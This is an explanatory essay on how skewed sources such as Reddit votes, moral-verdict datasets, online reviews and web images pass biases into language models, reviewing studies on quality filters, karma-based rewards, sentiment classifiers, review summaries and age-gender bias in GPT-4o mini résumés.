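Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether the filter could tell factually reliable news from unreliable news. They scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. With that many articles, any real difference would have to be small. This makes sense because the classifier learned only which words and short phrases are typical of the good examples, and an invented story can use the same ones as an accurate report.

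The filter was little better at judging essays from an English-language exam. Its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered.

School newspapers are an unusual kind of writing, and only a third of the good examples came from Reddit links, so the study doesn't isolate the taste of Reddit users. It also measured only the filter's scores, not whether training a model on the selected articles changed the model's answers.

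### From news style to helpful answers

More recent filters learn from other examples of good text, but Reddit scores still help choose those examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a popular filter that learned partly from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The filter's developers paired each question with its top-scoring answer. The rest of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers. The Olmo 3 filter follows the same design.

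In the rail example, choosing the top answer favoured the majority even when few people voted according to side. The effect here is probably much weaker, because the answers only teach the filter what good text looks like and the questions cover a wide range of subjects. This filter is more likely to pick up the answers' style than their opinions.

Earlier filters preferred a different style. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples include no encyclopedia articles or books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a filter trained this way and found that it gave some clear, informative texts almost no chance of being high quality. The filter may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of poor quality. If so, a decision about format reversed the preference for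 news in GPT-3's filtering.

Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics before ranking them for quality. An article about an election is then ranked only against other pages on its topic, so the filter can't favour politics over food the way the GPT-3 filter did, though it can still favour one way of writing about politics over another.

Some corpora also include Reddit comments themselves. The developers of the Allen Institute's Dolma corpus remove comments with a score below 3, the same minimum as in the rail example. *Dolma* (2024) explains that low scores are more common deep in a thread and in emotional exchanges. The rule therefore removes some comments that people disliked and others that hardly anyone saw. The developers also remove comments shorter than 500 characters and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits.

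Reddit material can also make up a sizeable share of the smaller mixtures used at the end of pretraining. *Introspective X Training* (2026) lists a source called "Reddit to Flashcards" in one such mixture for Olmo, where it supplies 9.5 billion tokens, about 9% of the total. The name suggests the developers turned Reddit threads into study questions.

Other developers have replaced votes with written instructions to a language model. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, the developers prompted one to grade pages as low, medium or high quality, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the grades. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses a prompt that gives 40% of the weight to grammar and clarity and counts misinformation and conspiracy theories as low quality, which requires a factual judgment that the GPT-3 filter could not make. But any slant in the grading model can influence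 which pages the next model trains on.

### Moral verdicts as training examples

Researchers have also trained models directly on a forum's judgments. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi's 2020 dataset, *Scruples*, comes from a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It pairs about 32,000 of these stories with 625,000 verdicts from other users.

The dataset keeps the number of votes for each verdict. If 12 of 20 people blame the narrator, a model can learn that readers split 60/40. A developer who kept only the most common verdict would teach the model that the narrator was simply wrong, as the minimum-score rule did with the rail line. Lourie and colleagues found that many of the stories were divisive, so this choice affects much of the data.

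Even with the counts kept, the verdicts aren't representative, because they come from people who enjoy judging strangers' disputes on Reddit. They also rest on one side's account of what happened. The dataset is meant to describe how people judge, not to prescribe what is right.

### Karma as a reward

Scott and Roberts trained a preference model on Reddit scores instead of the ratings that companies usually pay people to provide. They wanted language models to be better able to "read the room", for example by recognising when a joke is welcome. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits. They counted a comment as a success if it scored at least 40% as much as the comment it replied to, so a reply to a 50-point comment needed at least 20 points.

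In the rail forum, this rule would usually reward replies that sided with the majority. Across thousands of forums, opposing majorities could partly cancel out, but a lean across the whole site would remain. The finished preference model correctly classified 71% of comments it had not seen.

Scott and Roberts then used it to train six language models by trial and error, rewarding responses that it predicted would do well on Reddit. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat conversations and another on Reddit conversations. The version trained on chat conversations learned about Reddit's preferences only through the reward.

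Both versions of all six models improved slightly at recognising humour. The best result was 0.535, up from 0.512, on a benchmark with equal numbers of jokes and ordinary sentences. If those figures are accuracies, the model was still close to guessing. After training on ordinary chats, five of the six models also got better at identifying the sentiment of a text, and five produced less toxic language. Falcon 7B's toxicity score fell from 0.068 to 0.038. Training on Reddit conversations, however, made three of the models more toxic.

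The paper also reports less stereotyping after training on ordinary chats, but this depends on the baseline. The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped sentences and their opposites, so a score of zero should mean no preference. Five of the six models already gave higher probabilities to the opposites before training, and training moved them further from zero, making them less balanced. Race was an exception to the general pattern. Scott and Roberts think the preference model itself introduced some racial bias, because the problem persisted in models not trained on Reddit conversations.

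The main cost was truthfulness, which they measured with a test of common misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before | After training on ordinary chats | After training on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
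| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself reduces accuracy, since every model became less truthful even without training on Reddit text. They suggest that comments that succeed across many communities tend to do so by being less strictly accurate. Scores on a general knowledge test barely fell, so the models had probably not just forgotten facts.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, truthfulness fell in every condition, but all three Pythia models scored higher on truthfulness after training on Reddit conversations. Two of them ended up with almost identical scores despite a large difference in size, which may mean that the training damaged their answers in a way the test doesn't detect. The experiment also didn't test a reward based on anything other than Reddit, so it's hard to know how much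 of the decline comes from Reddit's preferences and how much from this kind of training in general.

Scott and Roberts warn that karma may reflect the demographics of Reddit's users and favour emotional content over accurate content. They did not test for political bias, so nobody yet knows whether their method also teaches a model the political views of Reddit's majority.

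## Product and restaurant reviews

On Reddit, voters select from what people have already written. With product reviews, much of the selection happens earlier, because most customers never write one.

Suppose 1,000 people buy the same kettle. If all of them rated it, 200 would give it five stars, 600 three stars and 200 one star, for an average of 3.0. But people with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews, and in this example delighted buyers write them more often than angry ones.

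| Opinion | Buyers | Share who write | Reviews | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 20% | 40 | 56% |
| 3 stars | 600 | 2% | 12 | 17% |
| 1 star | 200 | 10% | 20 | 28% |

The 72 reviews average about 3.6 stars, and only 17% of them are moderate, compared with 60% of buyers' opinions. The higher average and the shortage of moderate reviews are separate problems. If angry buyers also wrote reviews 20% of the time, the average would return to 3.0, but only 13% of the reviews would be moderate.

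Some selection also happens before anyone writes a review, because people mostly buy things they expect to like. Even if every buyer left a rating, the average would probably be higher than if people picked at random had rated the product.

### Why moderate customers are missing

In *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (2007), Hu, Pavlou and Zhang looked for both kinds of selection. The "J" is the shape of a chart with some one-star reviews, few in the middle and many with five stars. They collected about 4.3 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos, which averaged about four stars in each category. Then they gave one music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it. Sixty did, giving it an average of 3.12 stars, and only about 10% of them chose one or five stars. On Amazon, the same CD averaged 3.54 stars, and more than 60% of its ratings were one or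 five stars.

The students hadn't chosen the CD, so the comparison can't separate the effect of buying it from the effect of writing a review. Students given a free CD may also care less about it than fans who paid.

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) had a better baseline because a hotel group supplied satisfaction surveys from about 390,000 guests, which included their private ratings whether or not they later posted a review. Guests at both ends of the scale posted the most. Among guests the hotels hadn't asked for a review, the unhappiest were the most likely to post. Those who privately scored their stay at 4 out of 10 or below made up 5% of this group but 10% of its reviewers.

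The public ratings were still higher on average than the private ones, perhaps partly because unhappy guests softened their scores. The website showed unprompted reviewers the hotel's average rating while they wrote. Of those who had privately given 2 out of 10, 40% posted more than the equivalent one star, compared with only 4% among guests who wrote at the hotel's request without seeing the average. The private ratings aren't a perfect baseline, since only about 2% of guests answered the survey.

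In the kettle example, delighted buyers wrote twice as often as angry ones, the reverse of what the unprompted hotel guests did. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive* supports the example. It describes an analysis of over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, in which people with favourable opinions were much more likely to write than people with moderate or negative ones. The study itself, Schoenmueller's *The polarity of online reviews* (2020), found that how extreme a platform's reviews were depended on how selective its customers were about what they reviewed. Moderate reviews are consistently scarce across this research, though whether delighted or angry customers write more seems to vary.

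The usual explanation is that people get more out of sharing an extreme experience. In *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (2019), Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin proposed that people with moderate experiences also forget or lose interest sooner. In their model, a customer posts a review in each period with probability *r*. A customer who doesn't post drops out for good with probability *φ*. The chance of ever posting is then

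*r* / (1 − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose everyone who remembers an experience has the same 5% chance (*r*) of reviewing it in each period, but the chance of forgetting it (*φ*) is 5% per period for an extreme experience and 40% for a moderate one. About 51% of people with extreme experiences will eventually write a review, compared with 12% of people with moderate ones.

Brandes and colleagues tested the theory with a European travel website, which randomly assigned customers to get an email reminder one, two, five or nine days after a trip. At the same point after a trip, customers who had received the reminder wrote about 10% fewer extreme reviews than those who hadn't. That fits the theory, because a reminder should mostly bring back people who would otherwise have dropped out.

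### What changes when a company asks

The hotel group in Karaman's study asked a random quarter of its survey takers to post a review. Guests with moderate experiences responded to the request more than other guests, so the spread of public ratings came closer to the spread of private ratings. The public average didn't become more accurate, because prompted and unprompted reviews overstated the private average equally. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, found that customers of four online retailers gave up to half a star more when prompted by email than when they wrote unprompted.

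The most detailed evidence comes from Steam, an online shop for PC games. In October 2019 it began asking players for a review after they had played a game for about three hours. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) analysed 21.6 million Steam reviews of 315 games, each marked with how long the reviewer had played. Before the change, players wrote about as many reviews just after the three-hour mark as just before it. After the change, they wrote 4.25 times as many just after the mark as just before it.

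About 96% of the extra reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews from players who had played just under three hours. After allowing for the small difference that already existed, the prompt raised the share of positive reviews at the three-hour mark by 6.6 percentage points. In the games that Chen and colleagues could follow over the whole period, positive reviews per day nearly tripled, while negative ones rose by only a quarter.

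The silent players were not necessarily all enthusiasts. The prompt reached only people who had played for three hours, and players who dislike a game often stop sooner. Steam also lets reviewers choose only between recommending a game and not recommending it, so a player who would have given three stars may well recommend it.

The prompt had less effect on which games scored best. The match between players' and critics' rankings barely changed at first, then weakened for reasons Chen and colleagues couldn't identify. But scores became slower to fall. In months when ratings from players in their first two hours dropped sharply, a label like Steam's "Mostly Positive", calculated from reviews by players with just over three hours of play, would have fallen 42% of the time before the prompt and 12% afterwards. Problems serious enough for developers to acknowledge publicly still lowered the overall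 score, although the study had only 25 such cases from after the change.

Of the extra reviews in English, 71% had fewer than 50 characters, compared with 45% of the reviews from people who had played for just under three hours. The extra reviews may therefore add less praise to a training corpus than their number suggests.

Other fixes have side effects too. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, points out that strict checks on reviewers can reduce fake reviews but worsen selection bias.

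### How much of this reaches a model

A model that copied the 72 kettle reviews perfectly would write a five-star review 56% of the time if the prompt gave no hint of the rating. At a temperature of 0.5, that share would rise to 75%, and three-star reviews would fall to 7%. But websites usually print the star rating beside the text, so a model can learn what three-star reviews are like and write one on request.

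There is little direct evidence that large language models inherit the skew in reviews. To test this, researchers could follow the design of the partisan news study, training one copy of a model on the reviews that customers chose to write and another on reviews from every customer, then comparing the copies' opinions of the products. The studies of reviews and models described here instead measured the mistakes that finished models make with reviews, which can have many causes besides the training data. Reviews can also influence a model without any training, as when software shows them to a model that is choosing what to buy.

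### Do sentiment classifiers expect praise?

A sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, should lean towards "positive" on ambiguous texts if it has learned that most reviews are positive. Suppose a mixed review uses wording that is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. If the classifier has learned that positive and negative reviews are equally common, it should give this review a one in three chance of being positive. If it has learned that 80% of reviews are positive, the chance rises to two in three, because 0.8 × 1 is twice 0.2 × 2.

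*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, June 2026) tested four models on Amazon reviews in French and Japanese. The test set for each language had 250 reviews with four or five stars and 250 with one or two. Three of the models were large commercial ones, and the fourth, mDeBERTa, was a much smaller open model. The table shows the percentage of each kind of review that the models labelled correctly.

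| Model | French positive | French negative | Japanese positive | Japanese negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| mDeBERTa | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 84.4 |

In French, the three large models mislabelled positive reviews as negative more often than the reverse, which is the opposite of what a surplus of praise would predict. GPT-5.4 labelled 21 positive reviews as negative and only 2 negative ones as positive. In Japanese, the large models' errors leaned slightly the same way, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only mDeBERTa's errors in Japanese went in the predicted direction, with 39 negative reviews labelled as positive and 19 positive ones labelled as negative.

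Even that result is better explained by how the reviews were worded. Rajiv and colleagues read the 39 reviews and judged that 97% of them expressed dissatisfaction indirectly or began with something positive, such as praise for the design before a complaint that the product had broken. The large models labelled more than 80% of the same reviews correctly. mDeBERTa's developers had also fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which would not particularly bias it towards positive labels.

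The French errors seem to come from wording too. Between 67% and 79% of the positive reviews the large models got wrong contained words like "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Rajiv and colleagues don't report how often those words appeared in the reviews the models got right, so the figure is only suggestive. Some of the errors may not really be errors, because a four-star review can consist mostly of complaints and the models had to answer with a single word.

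The paper also cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5 tended to mistake negative reviews for positive ones, while GPT-4 did the reverse. Both models presumably learned from similar reviews, so the excess of positive reviews can't easily explain this difference.

The effect on a company's statistics depends on the mix of reviews as well as the classifier. If 80% of a product's French reviews are positive, GPT-5.4's error rates would lower the measured figure to about 73%, which would happen to hide some of the surplus of praise. In Japanese, mDeBERTa's error rates would turn an even split into 54% positive, but 80% positive into 77%. In the second case, it would still miss about one complaint in six, but it would mislabel a larger number of positive reviews as complaints because there are more of them.

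### Summaries that leave out one side

A model can also under-represent some reviewers when it summarizes their reviews, because a summary has room for only part of what they wrote. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) measured this in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* by having three small open models write 50-word summaries of sets of eight Amazon reviews.

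Li and colleagues' measure, Equal Coverage, uses a separate model to estimate how likely a given review is to support each sentence of the summary. The average over all the sentences is that review's coverage. Suppose six positive reviews of a kettle each have a coverage of 0.5 and two negative ones each have 0.1. The average for all eight is 0.4, so the positive reviews are 0.1 above it and the negative ones 0.3 below. The Equal Coverage score is the average of those two gaps, 0.2. A summary that covered both groups equally would score zero.

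Suppose another kettle has the same mix of reviews, but its summary favours the negative ones by the same amount. That summary would also score 0.2, although together the two summaries favour neither side. A second measure, Coverage Parity, is calculated by averaging the gaps across all products and only then removing the sign, so here it would be zero. It detects whether a model regularly favours the same side.

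To reduce the imbalance, Li and colleagues had each model write three summaries of every set of reviews. One used all the reviews, one left out a few from the most over-represented group, and one left out a few from the most under-represented group. They then trained the model to prefer the most balanced of the three summaries to the least balanced, and gave more weight to examples that would correct its overall lean. The table shows the scores on Amazon reviews, apparently multiplied by 100.

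| Model | Equal Coverage before | Equal Coverage after | Coverage Parity before | Coverage Parity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.95 | 6.87 | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 8.36 | 6.32 | 2.83 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 | 8.32 | 6.18 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

The training removed about four-fifths of the regular lean but only 14% to 26% of the imbalance within individual summaries. Some of the remaining imbalance may be unavoidable, since 50 words can't cover eight reviews equally well. Another language model judged the new summaries about as good as the old ones. Telling the model in the prompt how opinions were divided was simpler, but it did less for fairness on these reviews and made Gemma 2's summaries much worse.

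In a small test, human annotators also favored the new method. They compared 30 pairs of summaries, one from this method and one from a more standard form of preference training. They judged the new method's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the standard method's fairer in 9.

Both measures discard the direction of the gap, so the scores don't show which side the models neglected. The study can't confirm that summaries exaggerate praise, and it didn't look for the cause of the imbalance in the models' training data. It also compared the summaries with the reviews rather than with the opinions of all customers. A summary that represented the 72 kettle reviews in proportion would give about 17% of its space to moderate opinions, although 60% of the buyers held them.

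### Why Mexican food scored below Italian food

A tool for analysing reviews can be biased even when the bias does not come from the reviews. The programmer Robyn Speer demonstrated this in July 2017 in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial on building a simple sentiment classifier from popular free parts. While analysing restaurant reviews, she had noticed that Mexican restaurants kept getting lower sentiment scores for no good reason.

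She began with GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from Common Crawl's web pages. Each embedding is a list of numbers based on the words that appear near a given word. Using a published list of positive and negative English words, she then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their embeddings alone. It correctly classified about 95% of the listed words she had held back for testing. The program scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

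The program scored "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" at 1.41, and with "Mexican" at 0.39. Only the word for the cuisine changed, so it accounts for the whole difference. The program splits the sentence into six pieces, counting the "s" after the apostrophe, and averages their scores. The 1.65 gap between the Italian and Mexican sentences therefore means that "Italian" scored about 9.9 points higher than "Mexican". On the same scale, "low-cost" scored 9.2 and "totalitarian" scored −10.9.

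None of these steps used diners' ratings. The classifier learned which words were good or bad from the word list, and its only information about "Mexican" came from the words that appeared near it on web pages. Some of those pages were probably restaurant reviews, but most would have been about other subjects, such as politics or crime. The classifier didn't distinguish between these uses of the word, so negative associations with "Mexican" elsewhere on the web lowered its rating of the food.

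Names showed the same problem. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Speer scored 153 names typical of four ethnic groups in the United States and calculated an F-value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. A lower value means less ethnic bias. The F-value was 13.0 with GloVe and 15.6 with word2vec, a set of embeddings computed from Google News, so switching to professionally edited text didn't help.

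Speer then replaced the embeddings with ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set from her own project that its developers had adjusted to remove some racial and gender associations. The F-value fell to 3.8, and accuracy on the held-back words rose to 97.5%. She concluded that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Her result shows that a less biased classifier can be more accurate, but the extra accuracy could come from a database of general knowledge that Numberbatch draws on and GloVe does not. The differences between groups were still statistically significant, and the tutorial includes no new scores for the sentences about food.

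Six years later, Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tested a newer classifier, which was based on the small language model DistilBERT and had been downloaded more than 3.7 million times in the previous month. The classifier rated suggestions to go out for Cantonese, Tunisian or Polish food as more than 95% likely to be negative, but rated the same suggestion for Indian food as 86% likely to be positive. The post points out that a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect the writer's feelings, and someone who suggests going out for Polish food presumably likes the idea.

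Social prejudice can't explain all of these scores. The classifier rated barbecue as negatively as Polish food, and an example in the comments under the post, "Let's go eat babies", scored 97% positive. Its developers had fine-tuned it on sentences from film reviews, so it may be unreliable on short remarks about food.

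## Women shown younger than men in online images

Age is an unusually good way to check whether a source is skewed, because governments know roughly how old workers are, while few shops know what all their customers think. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in online pictures with official figures for the US workforce. The women in the pictures were consistently younger than the men, although working women and men are about the same age.

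### Why age makes a firmer baseline

Researchers have long disagreed about whether common stereotypes are accurate. Many stereotypes include a value judgement, such as that one group makes better leaders, which statistics cannot confirm or refute. Others concern something measurable in principle, like intelligence, but experts dispute the measurements. Stereotypes about how old the members of a group are can be checked more easily, because everyone has a date of birth.

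In US figures for 2011 to 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues found no year in which the share of women in an occupation was significantly related to the median age of its workers. In 2023, the correlation across 594 occupations was −0.046. They also note that American women outlive men by several years, but this is a weaker argument because many of those extra years come after retirement.

### 1.4 million images

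In August 2020, the team collected the first 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 English words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". They also repeated the searches with "female" or "male" in front of words that could apply to either sex. Software cropped the faces, and 6,392 online workers judged their sex and age, with three workers rating each face. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had already used the same pictures to study gender, but not age, in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024).

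Other collections contained dated photographs of celebrities, so the team could calculate each person's real age when the photograph was taken. The table shows the main results.

| Source | Faces | Basis for age | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, by occupation or role | 161,484 | Raters | 0.37 age groups |
| Google, with "female" or "male" added | 495,551 | Raters | 0.29 age groups |
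| Wikipedia, by occupation or role | 14,709 | Raters | 0.71 age groups |
| IMDb celebrities | 451,570 | Date of birth | 6.5 years |
| Google celebrities | 149,889 | Date of birth | 5.4 years |
| Wikipedia celebrities | 57,932 | Date of birth | 3.3 years |

Raters chose from seven age groups of different widths, so the first three results don't convert neatly into years. The midpoints of the 25–34 and 35–54 groups are about 15 years apart, so for faces in that range, a gap of 0.37 groups is very roughly five or six years.

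On IMDb, a film and television database, the most common age was in the 20s for women and 40 for men. Makeup, photo filters and raters' prejudices could make women look younger than they are, but they don't explain this gap, which is based on celebrities' dates of birth. The collection is skewed even if each photograph is accurate.

Researchers built some of the other collections to train face-recognition software. One of these, a set of more than 20,000 pictures from across the web, showed women as 5.1 years younger than men. So the skew exists in real training data, though not necessarily in the data used to train today's chatbots. In a set of celebrity clips from YouTube, the labels also described more of the women as young (33%, compared with 20% of the men).

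### What the census comparison can show

The comparison with the workforce is less precise than the one between faces because the team had no official figures on workers' ages by both sex and occupation. Instead, they matched 867 of their categories to census occupations, sorted these into five broad industries and compared the averages with figures for 2019 to 2023.

In sales, services and production, women were older than men in all of those years, but Google Images showed the men as older. In natural resources and construction, women were older in two of the years. In management, men were apparently older in the official figures too, so the images exaggerated a real difference.

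An industry average can hide differences within an occupation. If women entered a profession in large numbers only recently, its women would be younger than its men, and pictures that showed this would be accurate. Such professions probably can't explain the whole result, because the gap appears across thousands of categories. But the study can't show how much of the age gap in pictures of lawyers or surgeons, for example, is false. The baseline also covers only American workers. Searches from other countries produced similar pictures, but the team didn't compare them with those countries' workers.

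### A weak link with status

According to the paper, the age gap is largest for occupations with higher status and earnings, but the correlations are very small. The chance that men looked older than women had a correlation of 0.08 with how 1,002 Americans rated an occupation's status, and 0.11 with both an official measure of prestige and median earnings. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between occupations.

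Noise could partly explain why the relationship looks weak. The ordinary Google searches produced an average of only 47 faces each, so the measured gap for any one occupation is unreliable, which would make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

The correlation with the gender pay gap was 0.04. The paper reports this as statistically significant, based on 4,444 data points. But those points count the same occupations again for each year of pay data, even though the pictures don't change. Earnings figures were available for about 750 occupations. If each occupation were counted only once, a correlation of 0.04 would not be significant by the usual test, though the 0.11 correlation with earnings still would be.

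### How selection could produce the gap

Suppose half the women and half the men in a profession are 30 years old and the rest are 50, so both sexes have an average age of 40. Photographers photograph the younger women twice as often as the older women, but treat men of both ages alike. The average age of the women in the photographs falls to 36.7. If editors are then 1.5 times as likely to publish a picture if it shows a younger woman, the average drops to 35. If a search engine favours the younger women by another factor of 1.5, it drops to 33.6. The men still average 40, so three moderate preferences have created a gap of 6.4 years.

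One strong preference at a single step could produce the same gap, so the gap's size doesn't show where it came from. Guilbeault and colleagues measured the end result and did not test the steps separately.

The paper's best evidence is about who gets photographed. The celebrity pictures show that famous women really were younger than famous men, which the paper attributes to hiring and status in entertainment. But it has no data on all working actors, so it can't separate the effect of hiring from the effects of fame or photographers' choices. For ordinary jobs, the pictures may not show real workers. Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) describes the results of an occupation search as a wall of stock photos, in which the person labelled "accountant" may well be a model.

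The study has no direct evidence about which pictures editors reject. Testing that would require the unpublished pictures, perhaps from a photo agency's archive.

Guilbeault told Mother Jones that Google tries to show people what they are most likely to click on, which amplifies whatever is popular. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare the top 100 results with lower-ranked pictures. The age gap also appears in photographs from Flickr and news websites, so Google's ranking is unlikely to be the only cause.

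### Older men and younger women in text

Delecourt told Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley that the team analysed text because the gap shouldn't appear in writing if it came only from how people look in pictures.

They did so mainly with GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of the 2019 OpenAI model in the partisan news experiment. The model's embeddings of words and sentences are usually close together when the meanings are similar. The team wrote 50 sentences about males, such as "he is a boy", and 50 matching ones about females. They placed each of the 3,495 categories on a scale according to which set it was closer to, and built a second scale from sentences about young and old people.

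The gender and age scales had a correlation of 0.87, so the categories that the model associated with men were usually the ones it associated with older people. "Intern" and "secretary" were near the young, female end, while "chairman of the board" and "director of research" were near the old, male end. Eight other models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4, showed the same pattern.

The figure of 0.87 is far higher than any of the correlations for pictures, but it measures how the model arranges words, not the age it assigns to women in a given job. Some third quality could also contribute. For instance, if the sentences about men and those about older people were both closer to the language of high office, titles like "chairman" would score highly on both scales. The team got similar results with different sentences, which makes an accident of wording less likely but doesn't rule out a third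 quality.

The paper also uses the models as a proxy for the text they were trained on. That is reasonable if models copy the associations in their training data, but then the result can't be evidence that they do. A direct test would measure how age and sex are associated in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, and compare that with the model's associations.

### 34,560 résumés from GPT-4o mini

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues tested how a model handles sex and age when writing résumés. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, write résumés for 54 occupations. The prompt named an applicant and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, total years of relevant experience and a list of skills.

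The researchers used 16 female and 16 male names, such as Allison Baker and Matthew Owens, drawn from four ethnic groups. They matched the female and male names as closely as possible on popularity and on the age people associate with each name. Otherwise, the model could have made Allison younger because her name sounded more recent. There were 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total.

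On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.92 years less experience. In a separate test without names, the model chose the applicant's sex itself, and the men were 1.3 years older.

The team then had the same model score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older men generally scored highest, followed by older women, young women and young men, so the gap between older and young applicants was larger for men. ChatGPT ranked women as less qualified than men only among the older applicants, although Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* states this about women in general.

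The differences were small. Each extra year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. But the average scores plotted in the paper are all between 94 and 98, so a one-point difference could decide who makes a shortlist.

A more serious weakness of the scoring test is that GPT-4o mini scored résumés it had written itself. The older applicants' résumés probably described longer careers, so preferring them isn't necessarily age bias. The extra advantage for older men could come from the scoring or from the model having written stronger résumés for them. Testing the model on résumés that differ only in name and date of birth would separate these explanations.

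### Estimates after an image search

The study also included an experiment in which 459 Americans estimated the average age of workers in various occupations. One group first searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded a picture. The other searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Compared with this control group, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave ages 1.75 years lower, and those who had uploaded one of a man gave ages 0.64 years higher.

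Those figures imply a gap of about 2.4 years, yet the paper also reports one of 5.46 years between the same two groups of answers. One expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) treats the larger figure as the effect of Google's pictures. That reading can't be right, because participants chose which picture to upload, and those who already imagined an occupation as young and female may have been more likely to choose a woman.

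The control group, which saw no pictures of workers, also gave lower ages, by 2.15 years, for occupations its members thought of as mostly female. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is probably the fairest estimate of their effect.

### The untested link between source and model

The study provides strong evidence that online pictures are skewed, good evidence that GPT-4o mini portrayed women as younger in 2024, and some evidence that searching for pictures affects people's beliefs. It doesn't show that the pictures caused the model's behaviour, because the researchers didn't change any model's training data and OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4o mini was trained on. The model might have learned its assumptions from novels, news articles or real résumés posted online by people who aren't a random sample of workers.

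Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that the causal explanation is probably complex. His team suggests that one source of the bias could be the mostly male contributors to sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, but didn't test this.

The paper concludes that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. The 1.6-year gap in the résumés is larger than the gap in the real workforce, but nobody has measured the gap in the training data. The résumé gap is smaller than all three gaps in the celebrity photographs, so if those were typical of the training data, ChatGPT would have reduced the bias.

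*How far can bias go?* (2024) examined the link between training data and output more directly, for sex and occupation. It compared Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus, with the output of a base model trained on it. The proportions of women and men in the output closely followed those in the corpus, except that women were even scarcer in the output. A similar comparison for age would test whether models also inherit age bias from their training data.

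Post-training can change such assumptions too. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested four successive versions of an Olmo 3 model, using prompts that asked for stories about workers but didn't specify their sex. In the final version, the odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times those in the base model. The example dialogues used in post-training contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change. A finished model's assumptions about age could likewise differ from those it learned in pretraining.

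### Newer models

GPT-4o mini is now an old model, and later hiring studies mostly test sex or age separately. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on résumé screening. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men. Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear preference.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found that models scored women higher than men with identical qualifications in a Japanese setting. The preference was clear in four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men.

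These results are consistent with the 2024 experiment, in which young women also scored higher than young men. A model could favor women overall but favor men among older applicants, and a test that ignores age would not detect the preference for older men.

*BiasLab* (2026) gave ten models statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine favoured older workers, most only slightly. This is consistent with GPT-4o mini's higher scores for older applicants, but because the statements didn't mention sex, the results can't show whether older women benefit less than older men.

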